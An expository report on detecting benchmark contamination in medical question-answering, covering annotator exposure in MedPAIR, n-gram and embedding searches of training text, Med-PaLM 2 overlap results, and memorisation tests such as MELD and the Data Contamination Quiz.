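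Testing bodies also look for candidates whose answers are unusually similar to each other's. Shared correct answers are weak evidence, since good candidates will choose the same correct options. Shared wrong answers are more suspicious, but some wrong options attract many people, so the analyst has to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. The evidence is strongest when investigators find a leaked answer key that contains errors. A candidate who reproduces those errors, and scores better by the leaked key than by the real one, has very probably used it.

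In January 2024 the organisation behind the main US medical licensing exam used this kind of evidence on a large scale. Citing a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal, it invalidated the scores of a group of examinees and required them to take validation exams (USMLE, 2024). MDedge, a medical news site, reported the grounds given to one of them, Latika Giri: an extremely improbable similarity to the answers of others who took the same version at about the same time, unusually high performance, and abnormal response times. Giri denied cheating and sued.

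MDedge also reported that a federal judge, citing public safety, refused in February 2024 to temporarily restore the scores of 832 graduates. He dismissed the suit in January 2025, so the statistical evidence never went to trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), he held that the plaintiffs had waived their claims by signing release forms and had not stated a valid discrimination claim anyway.

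Even a strict statistical test can flag innocent people. About 46,000 graduates take the USMLE each year, so a threshold that only one honest candidate in 1,000 crosses by chance would still flag about 46 of them. A validation exam is a sensible response if its questions have not leaked, because only candidates who know the material should do well again.

### How much exposure could have changed MedPAIR

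Nobody suspects the MedPAIR trainees of cheating, but some of them had seen some of the questions. Hao and colleagues collected 6,224 answers, of which 2,918, or 46.9%, were correct. Suppose that 8.6% of the answers were to items the trainees had seen, as the survey suggests, and that they got all of those right. That accounts for 535 correct answers. Of the remaining 5,689 answers, 2,383 were correct, which is 41.9%. By the inflation identity,

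0.086 × (1 − 0.419) ≈ 0.050

so exposure raised the trainees' accuracy by at most about five percentage points. This limit assumes that the seen items would otherwise have been no harder than the rest. It also depends on the survey, which is the bigger problem. If the true share of seen items were 16%, the top of the survey's 95% interval, the limit would be ten points.

The actual inflation was probably well below the limit, because people do not remember every answer. The table applies the gains from the exam studies to the same 8.6% share of seen items.

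| Assumed effect of having seen an item | Accuracy on seen items | Inflation | Seen items as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points, as for the family doctors | 47.5% | 0.1 points | 8.7% |
| 11 points, as in Berlin | 57.0% | 0.9 points | 10.4% |
| Every seen item answered correctly | 100% | 5.0 points | 18.3% |

Skipping may have affected the baseline more than exposure did. Trainees skipped a fifth of the questions, and if those counted as wrong, their accuracy would be about 37% instead of 46.9%. The limit on inflation from exposure would hardly change. It would be 4.6 points, assuming that trainees never skipped an item they had seen.

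The last column of the table matters for the relevance ratings, which are MedPAIR's main product. Discarding the ratings of trainees who answered wrongly is a reasonable way to exclude people who misunderstood a case, but it favours people who remembered the answer. If *s* is the share of answers to seen items, *a* the accuracy on them and *A* the overall accuracy, then

seen share of the ratings kept = *s* × *a* / *A*

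In the extreme case this is 0.086 × 1 / 0.469, or 18%, more than twice the share among all answers.

The effect is strongest on hard questions, where few people get the answer right by reasoning. Trainees answered 84.2% of the MMLU items correctly but only 23.5% of the MedXpertQA items. If 8.6% of the answers in each set came from memory, those answers would account for 10% of the ratings kept for MMLU and 37% for MedXpertQA. The MedXpertQA figure would have to come from trainees who knew the items in their original wording.

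A trainee who remembers the answer can rate each sentence by how well it fits that answer. Everyone in Hao and colleagues' study answered before rating, so some hindsight was unavoidable, but a trainee who worked out the diagnosis at least knows which clues led to it. When the researchers removed the sentences that trainees had rated as irrelevant or of low relevance, GPT-4o's accuracy on the MedXpertQA items rose from 16.4% to 41.2%. If some trainees based their ratings on a remembered answer, the shortened cases may have pointed the model towards it.

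Because the survey did not ask about individual items, Hao and colleagues cannot remove the affected ratings. They could still compare the ratings of trainees who reported no exposure with those of trainees who reported a lot. Response times are less useful because they include the time trainees spent rating sentences. Trainees averaged 3.26 minutes on items they got right and 3.30 minutes on items they got wrong. A future study could record the time to the answer separately.

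### Human baselines and answer keys

An error of one or two points in a human baseline matters only when people and models score about the same. On MedPAIR's MedBullets items, GPT-4o scored 74.5% and the trainees 65.8%. Correcting the trainees' score for exposure would widen that gap and correcting the model's would narrow it, so correcting only one could make the comparison worse. It would be better to report both scores on items the annotators say they have not seen, next to the full results, although those items may differ in difficulty and the model may have seen them.

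Exposure is a bigger problem when researchers use annotators to check an answer key. An annotator who chooses the keyed answer because they remember it adds no evidence that the key is right. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and annotators who reason independently choose the keyed answer 80% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If one such annotator agrees with a key, the chance that the key is wrong falls from 5% to 0.7%. If a fifth of annotators' answers repeat a remembered key, the chance falls only to 1.7%. If all the answers do, it stays at 5%, however many annotators agree.

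Researchers checking an answer key should not count agreement from annotators who remember the item. Their disagreement is still worth a closer look, because they know the published answer and reject it anyway. Items with a known key error can also reveal exposure. If annotators choose the wrong keyed answer much more often than other doctors who have never seen the item, they probably learned it from the question bank.

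## Searching training text for benchmark questions

A developer who has a model's training text can search it for benchmark questions, which is more direct than asking annotators what they remember. Google did this for its medical model Med-PaLM 2 and found matches for under 1% of MedQA items but almost half of the items in one MMLU subject. The model was usually slightly more accurate on the matching items, though on most benchmarks chance could explain the difference. Such results depend heavily on how much text has to match to count, and a search for identical wording cannot find reworded or translated items.

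### How the search works

Most developers search for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training dataset, describes how its developers prepare benchmark text for this search. They convert the text to lower case and a standard character encoding, split it into tokens and remove common words such as "the". They then cut each item into overlapping runs of 13 tokens, discard exam instructions and other boilerplate, and drop any run that also occurs in the benchmark's train split. Finally, they index the remaining runs.

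The next step is to compare the training text with this index. The search in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, looks for any shared run of eight tokens, then extends the match one token at a time to see how far the identical text continues. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model family, describes a tool that samples runs at regular intervals instead of checking every one.

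Finally, the developer has to decide how much overlap counts as a match. The strictest rule flags an item if it shares even one run with the training text. Under that rule, *GLaM* (2021) flagged 9,361 of the 9,536 items in DROP, a reading benchmark, probably because DROP's passages come from Wikipedia. Most later rules use a proportion instead:

share matched = runs of the item found in the training text / all runs in the item

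*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching internet-scale text, measures the share of a benchmark item's 50-character sequences that appear in the text. It labels the item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how much contamination a search finds. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) collects the rules that earlier developers used. For Meta's Llama 2, the contaminated share was 8–11% with a threshold of 80% and 15–26% with a threshold of 20%, on largely the same benchmarks. For Llama 3, Meta used whichever threshold gave the largest significant estimate of how much contamination had helped on each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but it tends to overestimate the effect's size.

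### One patient case at two thresholds

Consider this invented stem:

> A 45-year-old man presents to the emergency department with two hours of crushing chest pain. He takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?

It has 34 words, counting "45-year-old" as one, and so contains 27 overlapping runs of eight words and 22 of thirteen. The table shows how many of these runs a search would find in each of five training texts if common words were not removed first.

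| Training text | Eight-word runs found (of 27) | Thirteen-word runs found (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 27 | 22 |
| Copy with the age changed to 46 | 25 | 20 |
| Copy with lisinopril changed to losartan | 19 | 9 |
| A woman with a swollen knee, same closing question | 5 | 0 |
| The same case, completely reworded | 0 | 0 |

If one shared run of words is enough to count as a match, the shorter threshold wrongly flags the question about the woman with the swollen knee. The 13-word threshold avoids this mistake by one word, because the closing question has 12. Many real items end with "the most appropriate next step in the management of this patient", which makes the closing question 16 words long and would cause a false match at the longer threshold too.

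Shorter runs of words match more stock phrases, such as "presents to the emergency department." *IronLLM* (2026) uses five-word runs to search the training text of a small model built for robots and other devices, and it compensates by giving common wording less weight than rare wording.

Requiring 80% of the runs to match solves the knee problem and still catches the copy with the new age at both lengths. But it misses the copy with the new drug, where 70% of the eight-word runs and 41% of the thirteen-word runs survive. Changing the drug breaks more runs than changing the age because the drug is in the middle of the stem, where more runs contain it. Both drugs lower blood pressure, so anyone who had learned the answer from the altered copy would also know the answer to the original.

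Longer stems tolerate small changes better. A 100-word stem has 88 thirteen-word runs, and changing one word breaks at most 13 of them, leaving at least 85% intact. The question about ultrasound and aneuploidy has twelve words, so it contains no thirteen-word run. Such items need a separate rule, or the search will silently skip them.

### What Google found for Med-PaLM 2

In the main medical example, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) counted an item as overlapping if its whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any document used to train the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. They left out the answer options because websites order and format them differently, which could hide real copies. The preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023),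 also gives results for a 120-character threshold. The table shows accuracies for the 512-character rule, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Overlap at 512 characters | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Overlap at 120 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.9% | 85.3% (83.4–87.3) | 91.7% (76.0–100) | 11.2% |
| PubMedQA | 1.2% | 74.1% (70.2–78.0) | 66.7% (28.9–100) | 13.4% |
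| MedMCQA | 21.4% | 70.5% (68.9–72.0) | 75.0% (72.2–77.9) | 24.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 20.8% | 88.6% (84.3–92.9) | 87.3% (78.5–96.1) | 21.1% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 48.0% | 92.3% (85.1–99.6) | 91.7% (83.8–99.5) | 56.0% |
| MMLU anatomy | 27.4% | 82.7% (75.2–90.1) | 89.2% (79.2–99.2) | 28.9% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 29.0% | 89.1% (84.7–93.5) | 92.4% (86.6–98.2) | 54.8% |
| MMLU college biology | 41.7% | 95.2% (90.7–99.8) | 96.7% (92.1–100) | 47.9% |
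| MMLU college medicine | 27.2% | 78.6% (71.4–85.7) | 91.5% (83.5–99.5) | 40.5% |

The overlap counts don't show that MedQA was much cleaner than the rest, because the test is harder for long questions to meet. A typical MedQA stem is longer than 512 characters, so it counts as overlapping only if the training text contains a long, unbroken copy, whereas a one-line genetics question counts if that line appears. Lowering the threshold to 120 characters raised the number of overlapping MedQA items from 12 to 142, while the number for MedMCQA, which has short questions, hardly changed. Some of the 130 extra MedQA items may be partial or lightly edited copies, and others may share only stock phrases.

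Med-PaLM 2 was more accurate on the overlapping items than on the rest in six of the nine benchmarks. The difference was statistically significant only for MedMCQA, at 4.6 percentage points with an interval of 1.3 to 7.7. If exposure caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall MedMCQA score by only about one point. The difference may also arise because the most widely circulated questions are easier. MedQA had twelve overlapping items, far too few to compare accuracy.

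At a threshold of 120 characters, the preprint again describes the difference as significant for only one benchmark, but the intervals in its table exclude zero for two. The second is professional medicine, where accuracy was 94.6% on overlapping items and 84.6% on the others. This is some evidence that the longer threshold missed copies that affected accuracy, although one such result in nine comparisons could be due to chance.

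The analysis has two larger gaps. Singhal and colleagues could not tell which overlapping questions appeared with their answers, and they searched only the text used to train the underlying model. They then trained Med-PaLM 2 on 193,000 exam questions from the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA, and the search would have missed any near-copies of test items among those questions.

Another Google study suggests that the 512-character rule at least produces few false matches. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found overlap for 51. None of the 65 reports from 2022 or later matched, so the false-match rate for such texts is probably below 5%. The model's accuracy did not differ substantially between the older and newer reports.

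### What newer medical models disclose

Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and its best MedQA score, 86.5%, is about ten points below the current record. Newer medical models differ a lot in what their developers disclose about contamination.

Google trained its open MedGemma models on the training splits of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and several other datasets. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that test items from older public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. It treats MedXpertQA as unseen because the developers used no data from it.

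A model trained on MedQA may have seen a few MedXpertQA test items even if its developers never used MedXpertQA. *MedPsy* (2026), which describes a small medical model, reports finding questions from MedQA's train split in the MedXpertQA test set. The paper's string matching removed only 17 of 2,450 MedXpertQA items, but it probably missed questions that had been reworded more heavily.

MMLU was the benchmark most affected in the MedPsy check. The developers removed 125 of its 1,089 health items (11.5%), compared with three MedQA items and none from PubMedQA. The larger MedPsy model's MMLU score then fell from 89.7% to 88.6%. A small MedGemma 1.5 model, which had not trained on MedPsy's data, fell further, from 67.7% to 64.8%, so the drop doesn't by itself show that contamination had inflated MedPsy's score. The removed items were probably easier than average, or perhaps other models had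 seen them too. The check covered only MedPsy's synthetic training data, not the text used to train its base model, Qwen3.

The most open example is MeditronFO, a set of medical models released with their training data. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) first looked for training samples that shared any eight-token run with a test item, then compared the two texts more closely. They removed 4,197 of 600,361 samples. Most of the removed samples matched test questions from MedMCQA (2,856) or PubMedQA (1,000), and nearly all came from existing public question sets rather than from questions a language model wrote for the project.

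Some developers report contamination as a share of training data and others as a share of test items, so their percentages can mislead. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed 0.7% of their training samples, whereas Google's 21.4% for MedMCQA is a share of test items. K2-Horizon's developers call contamination rare because at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of their training data matched a benchmark. But if a collection of 10 million documents contained one copy of every MedQA test item, the entire test would be contaminated even though only 0.013% of the documents were.

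### The Marin project's sudden gain

Marin, an open project that trains language models, shows how a search can explain a suspicious result. *Medical Data Anneal*, a short report by its developers, describes training a model for four passes over about 500 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The model's scores on six medical and biological MMLU subjects rose sharply.

| MMLU subject | Before | After |
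|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| High-school biology | 0.674 | 0.816 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Medical genetics | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| College medicine | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| College biology | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.721 |

The developers suspected contamination and searched the new training data for MMLU questions. For matches of ten consecutive words, the overlap score, apparently the share of MMLU items with a match, was 0.01 for MedMCQA and 0.195 for a collection called lavita-allprocessed. The matches they read in MedMCQA were mostly stock wording such as "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step", which is ten words long. In lavita-allprocessed, they found matching patient details, including a 42-year-old man who sees a doctor because of malaise.

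Searching for longer runs distinguished MedMCQA from lavita-allprocessed without anyone having to read the matches. At a run length of fifteen, the score for MedMCQA fell to 0.00025, a fortieth of its previous value, while the score for lavita-allprocessed fell by only a third, to 0.132. A copied patient case continues past the point where stock phrases end, which is after about a dozen words. Running the search at two lengths is therefore an easy way to tell whether the matches deserve attention.

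After decontamination, the average score was 0.603, almost exactly where it had started. The developers report that every subject still did very well except biology, which fell sharply for reasons they could not explain. Because the average combines gains in some subjects with a loss in biology, its return to the starting level does not mean that contamination caused the whole 12-point gain. Contamination was clearly present, but this experiment does not show how much of the 24-point jump in professional medicine it caused.

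### Matching the question without the answer

A copied stem matters less if the correct answer is missing. A model trained on practice questions without an answer key learns to predict the wording of the cases, but not which option is right. If the answer follows the stem, the model can learn the two together and later answer just by recognising the question.

Some developers search for answer text as well as the question. *DataComp-LM* (2024) counts a match with MMLU only if the question and at least one of its options appear in the same text. This rule excludes texts that contain only the question, but it includes pages that list all the options without marking the correct one. K2-Horizon's developers match questions and answers separately, while IronLLM's developers combine the overlap of both into a single score.

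There seem to be no published figures for how often medical stems appear in training text with and without their answers, but machine translation offers a comparison. The original sentence corresponds to the question, and its translation to the answer. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that about 10% of test items overlapped substantially with the training text. Most of these matched on only the original or only the translation, and a small subset matched on both.

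Matches can also come from text that was never part of a test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched four large text collections for 13-word sequences from twelve benchmarks. MMLU was one of three benchmarks with noticeable overlap, but the matches were shared encyclopedic passages, not leaked answers.

PubMedQA is different because the source article contains both the question and the answer. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains on biomedical literature, therefore removed every article that shared a 13-token run with a test item's question, context or answer. This should remove most of the source articles, but not a later review that summarises the same finding in its own words.

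Finding the answer can be harder than finding the stem. An exam paper may print its key as a list of letters on the last page, far from the questions. A candidate may write on a forum that the ultrasound question was about aneuploidy and the answer was cystic hygroma. Such a post reveals the question's topic and its answer but shares no long run of words with the item.

### What identical wording misses

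The forum post is one example of the exposures that a verbatim search cannot detect. K2-Horizon's developers state that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training dataset translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can evade a verbatim search and still inflate scores. Its developers therefore searched the English text before translating it. Ordinary web text is harder to check this way because a USMLE question may already be in Chinese or Spanish when the developer collects it.

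Software faults can also hide matches. The first version of Olmo 3's search missed a well-known reading benchmark because of an error in preparing the text. A developer can check for such faults by planting exact and slightly altered copies of some test items in a sample of the training data, then running the search. The share of each kind of copy that the search finds is a direct estimate of its sensitivity to that kind.

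Training text may contain many reworded copies of test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", texts with nearly the same content as a test item but different wording. In *soft contamination*, one of the researchers reports that they found such duplicates in Olmo 3's training text for 76% of the items in one programming benchmark and for every item in another. In controlled experiments, training on duplicates raised scores by up to 22 percentage points. These were programming and logic tests, where many people write their own versions of the same small exercise. Medical questions may have fewer duplicates, but question banks also contain many variations on classic cases.

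### Searching by meaning

The usual remedy is to search by meaning. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The developer then compares every test item with every training text, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The developer treats pairs that score above a chosen threshold as possible copies.

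This can find the reworded chest-pain case from the table above, but it can also flag a case about a different man with chest pain. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on a medical model, inspected all twelve pairs with a similarity above 0.9. Although that threshold looks strict, eight of the pairs were false matches that shared only generic medical phrasing, such as a 45-year-old man presenting with some complaint. A lower threshold would probably find more true copies, but also many more false matches.

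Medicine makes this problem worse, because two people who independently write a question about a heart attack will mention similar symptoms, tests and treatments. A variant in which changing one laboratory value changes the correct answer is also almost identical in meaning to the original. IronLLM's developers deal with both cases by counting a sample only if it has the same meaning and asks for the same thing as the test item, and by excluding texts that are related but independently written. This definition is sensible, but an embedding alone cannot apply it, so a person or another model has to read the flagged pairs.

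Another obstacle is that computing embeddings for trillions of words takes much more processing power than looking up identical runs of words. IronLLM's developers used the verbatim search for the general training text and searched by meaning only in the much smaller set of fine-tuning examples. This is a reasonable compromise, since fine-tuning sets often contain exam questions with their answers, but it leaves paraphrases in the general text undetected.

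### Who can run the search

Anyone can search the training text of a fully open model, but for most other models only the developer can. Singhal and colleagues could measure overlap for Med-PaLM 2 but not for GPT-4, its main competitor, because OpenAI had not released the training data.

Outsiders can still ask developers to run the search for them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers should publish either their training data or their overlap results. Writer, a company that builds language models, ran the paper's script on its own training data and published the results without releasing the data. Readers have to trust that the company searched all of the data, but they know exactly which rule it used to identify overlap. A similar arrangement for MedQA and MedMCQA would be easy to set up.

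Without the model developer's help, outsiders can only search the web for the items, as PersianMedQA did for its exam questions. A hit shows that an item was available but doesn't show that a particular model learned from it, because the developer may have excluded that website or the page may have appeared after training ended. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that the model hasn't seen an item, because pages disappear and search engines do not cover questions behind a login. The date of a page can help a little, since a copy that appeared after a model's training data ended cannot be the source.

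## Asking a model to complete a question or pick out its original wording

An auditor who cannot search a model's training text can still test what the model remembers of it, usually by showing it the first half of a question and comparing its continuation with the real second half. If the question is long, a nearly exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen it. A failed match is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because models rarely reproduce the text they were trained on. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu trained two models on texts they chose. A completion test detected at most 1% of those texts, while a multiple-choice test of recognition detected 70% to 87%.

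### Why exact wording points to exposure

The argument for completion tests is that a model could not produce the exact words of a question's hidden half through luck or medical knowledge, so it must have seen them. If a case begins with a man with crushing chest pain, a model can use medical knowledge to predict that the case will mention an electrocardiogram, but not whether the writer put it before or after the blood pressure, or shortened it to "ECG".

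The more words a model has to guess, the less likely it is to match the original by luck. Suppose its best guess for the next word of an unseen medical text is right 60% of the time, and the guesses are independent. Half of a typical American licensing question has about 50 words, and a stock closing question may account for 12 of them. The chance of getting all the other 38 right is 0.6³⁸, or less than one in 100 million.

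A model can complete a short question word for word without having seen it. The invented chest-pain stem from the discussion of overlap searches has 34 words, and its first half ends with "He takes". The hidden half consists of "lisinopril for high blood pressure" and a question about the most appropriate next step in management. That leaves only five words to guess. With a 0.6 chance of guessing each word, the chance of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, a model that had seen none of them would complete about 78 perfectly.

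Even an exact match on a long question does not always mean the model saw the question itself. The question writer may have copied a sentence from a textbook that is also in the training data. A model with web access could look the question up, so the auditor has to switch that access off.

Completing a question can be evidence that a model has seen it, but a failed completion doesn't rule this out, because experiments with known training data show that models usually don't recite most of what they have seen.

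### How MELD scores a completion

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* introduced the best-known completion test in medicine, the memorization effects Levenshtein detector (MELD). MELD splits each question in half and gives the model the first half at temperature zero, so the model always picks the most likely next token. The model generates as many tokens as the hidden half contains, and MELD compares its output with the hidden half.

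The comparison uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. "Hypotension" becomes "hypertension" in two edits: replace the "o" with an "e" and insert an "r". MELD converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − distance / largest possible distance

The largest possible distance is the length of the longer text. For these two words it is 12, so they are 83% similar despite having opposite meanings. MELD counts a similarity of at least 95% as a near-exact match and reports the share of items that reach it.

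The hidden half of the chest-pain stem has 107 characters. The table shows how four possible continuations would score.

| Continuation after "He takes" | Edits needed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The exact original | 0 | 100% |
| The original with losartan instead of lisinopril | 8 | 92.5% |
| "no medications." and then the same closing question | 28 | 73.8% |
| "I can't continue this text." | at least 80 | at most 25.2% |

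One wrong drug name puts the similarity below the threshold here, but if the hidden half were 300 characters long, the same mistake would leave the similarity at 97%. The third continuation could easily come from a model that has never seen the question but has learned how exam questions end. A refusal scores low even if the model has memorized the question.

The MELD appendix gives two formulas for similarity. Its text uses the one above, but its pseudocode divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of both texts. If matching characters are those that appear in the same order in both texts, the pseudocode's formula gives the third continuation a score of 81% instead of 74%. Researchers who report MELD scores should state which formula they used.

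GPT-4 regenerated 17% of the tested questions from SQuAD 2.0, a general reading benchmark, with 99% overlap. On two sets of official USMLE practice questions, it did not reach 50% overlap on any question. The researchers concluded that these questions were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data, citing a paywall as one reason. However, the paywall covers only the 2,173 self-assessment questions. The other set, a sample exam of 376 questions, is available as PDF files on the USMLE website.

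The researchers describe MELD as having high precision but unknown recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that the model has seen, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of seen items that MELD flags. Precision should be high for long questions because a near-exact match is unlikely to occur by chance. Recall is unknown because nobody outside OpenAI can say which questions GPT-4 saw but failed to recite.

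A result of zero is hard to interpret when the test's sensitivity, the share of seen questions that the model can recite, is unknown. When a test finds no matches among *n* items, the 95% upper limit on the match rate is about 3/*n*. For the 2,173 self-assessment questions that is 0.14%, but it limits only the share GPT-4 can recite. The limit on the share it has seen is 0.14% divided by the sensitivity. That gives 0.8% if GPT-4 recites 17% of the questions it has seen, and 14% if it recites 1%. If it recites 0.1%, the result sets no limit. The 17% from SQuAD is a poor guide, because SQuAD questions are much shorter than patient cases.

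### Why OpenAI's models score low

In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used MELD to screen a benchmark of 862 hard questions drawn from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MMLU and four other sets. They split the question text and left out the answer options. The OpenAI models they tested, all since superseded, had median similarities of 20–25%. Three models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored much higher. Their similarities were mostly 60–90% on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and some completions were more than 95% accurate.

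A similarity of 20–25% is close to what unrelated English texts would have, because some letters and spaces match by chance. For example, "lisinopril for high blood pressure" and "no medications" are 18% similar. An OpenAI model's typical completion therefore shows no sign of the original wording.

The higher scores are only partly due to memorization. Shao and colleagues attributed some of the high-scoring completions for MedMCQA and MedExQA, a set covering less common specialties, to standard medical terminology. MedMCQA questions also average only about 19 tokens, so a model has just nine or ten to predict. The completions above 95% on MMLU are harder to explain without prior exposure to the questions, and MMLU also stood out in developers' searches of training text.

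Shao and colleagues treat the OpenAI models as having the lowest risk of contamination and use them for their main comparisons. But training that discourages a model from reciting can also lower its MELD similarity score, even if the model has seen the test items. Golchin and Surdeanu found that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed a benchmark item exactly, while a November 2023 version often declined to complete such items. They attribute the change to new safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text.

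Given half a patient case, a chat model may also discuss the diagnosis or ask for the missing findings instead of continuing the text. Or OpenAI may have removed benchmark questions from its training data more carefully than other developers did. The MELD scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

As a control, researchers could use the same prompt to ask each model to complete passages it almost certainly knows. If a model declines or fails on those too, researchers cannot infer from its low score on medical questions whether it has seen them. The passages should be under copyright, like most practice questions, because a model might recite an old poem but refuse to recite an exam question.

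Similarity was lower on the 862 hard questions than on the full benchmarks they came from, probably in part because of how the questions were selected. Shao and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. A model that has memorised a question and its answer will usually get it right, so this filter would tend to remove memorised questions even without MELD. The hard subset may well be cleaner, but its questions are still public.

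### MedFact's low overlap

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a benchmark of 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contain a factual error for the model to find. The benchmark should be new to every model because its texts come mainly from a company's internal medical encyclopedia, which was not public.

He and colleagues gave nine models the first half of every text and scored the continuations with ROUGE, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 counts single words that both texts contain, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. GPT-4.5 had the highest averages, 0.155 on ROUGE-1 and 0.144 on ROUGE-L.

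These scores are evidence that the models cannot generally recite the published MedFact texts, but much weaker evidence that the models had never seen the source material. He and colleagues had language models paraphrase each text before releasing the benchmark, so a model that had memorised the original encyclopedia entry would tend to reproduce the original wording and score low against the paraphrase.

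An average ROUGE-1 score can also hide a few memorised texts. GPT-4.5 would have the same average if it had reproduced 42 of the texts perfectly and scored 0.138 on the rest. Reporting how many completions were nearly exact, as MELD does, would avoid this problem.

Doubao-Seed-1.6 had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.133 without its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, and 0.082 with it. If both modes use the same underlying model, as He and colleagues imply, exposure cannot explain the difference, so the score also depends on how a model responds. All nine scores are hard to interpret because there was no comparison text that the models had certainly seen. The private source is better evidence that MedFact is new than the completion test is.

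### Recognising the original among paraphrases

People can often recognise a sentence they could not have recited, and the Data Contamination Quiz applies this idea to models. For each benchmark item, GPT-4 writes versions that replace some words with synonyms but keep the meaning and sentence structure. The tested model must then pick the original from a list that also includes three of these versions and the option "none of these". It answers with a single letter, so safeguards against reciting text do not block its answer.

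Models tend to prefer certain positions in a list, so Golchin and Surdeanu start with a quiz that contains four rewritten versions and no original. They then try the original in each position that the model picked less than a fifth of the time, and take the highest rate of correct picks as their upper estimate. In a trial on 100 news items, GPT-4 never chose positions B, C or D when the original was absent. When they put the original in B, C and D in turn, GPT-4 picked it 88, 80 and 75 times, so the upper estimate was 88%.

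The lower estimate corrects for lucky picks:

lower estimate = (rate with original − rate without original) / (1 − rate without original)

If a model chooses a position 8% of the time when the original wording isn't there and 87% of the time when it is, the lower estimate is (0.87 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 85.9%.

To test the method, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were newer than the models. MeetingBank contains meeting summaries, and AuTexTification contains texts for telling human writing from machine writing. They then tested 100 items at a time. The table gives the upper estimates from the quiz.

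| Model and dataset | Completion test, all seen | Quiz, all seen | Quiz, half seen | Quiz, none seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 1% | 87% | 49% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 1% | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 1% | 85% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 0% | 74% | 47% | 2% |

This completion test differed slightly from MELD. It named the dataset in the prompt, showed the model between 40% and 70% of each item, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the continuation was a near-exact match. It still missed almost all of the text the model had seen, which suggests that low completion scores are normal even for seen text.

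The quiz did far better, but its estimates for the half-seen sets look more accurate than they are. For GPT-3.5 on AuTexTification, the reported precision and recall imply that the quiz found 35 of the 50 seen items and wrongly flagged 13 of the 50 unseen ones. The misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the quiz estimated that 48% of the items had been seen, close to the true 50%. Specificity was only 74% in that test, compared with 95% when the model had seen none of the items. An auditor would need higher accuracy to remove individual contaminated questions.

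Golchin and Surdeanu also compared the quiz results with those of OpenAI's own searches of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI reported that about 25% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was contaminated, whereas the quiz estimate was 56–57%. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the gap to contamination that OpenAI's search missed. The quiz could also be flagging items that GPT-4 had not seen, and the comparison alone does not show which explanation is right.

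They did not use any medical datasets, where synonyms are a particular problem. Doctors describe chest pain as "crushing", and a rewritten version with "pulverising" would sound wrong to anyone who has read medical cases. A model could then pick the original because it sounds natural, even if it has never seen the question. Replacing a precise term with a looser one may also change the diagnosis. Medical researchers could measure the resulting false alarms by giving models the same quiz on newly written questions. They could also show the options to doctors who have not seen the questions. If the doctors can pick out the original, the options are unsuitable for the test.

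### Guessing a missing answer option

TS-Guessing, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a model remembers a question's answer options. The auditor hides one wrong option and asks the model to supply its exact wording. In a variant, the auditor hides a word in the question instead. The test became known for its results on MMLU. Other researchers reverse the task and ask a model to reconstruct the question stem from its options.

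Hiding a wrong option makes sense because a model can often work out the right one. In the ultrasound question about aneuploidy, a knowledgeable model could supply "cystic hygroma" without having seen the question. The wrong option "single umbilical artery" is harder to guess, since the writer could have chosen several other ultrasound findings. But only a few findings are plausible, and each has a standard medical name. Reproducing an answer option exactly is therefore much weaker evidence of exposure than reproducing half a patient case.

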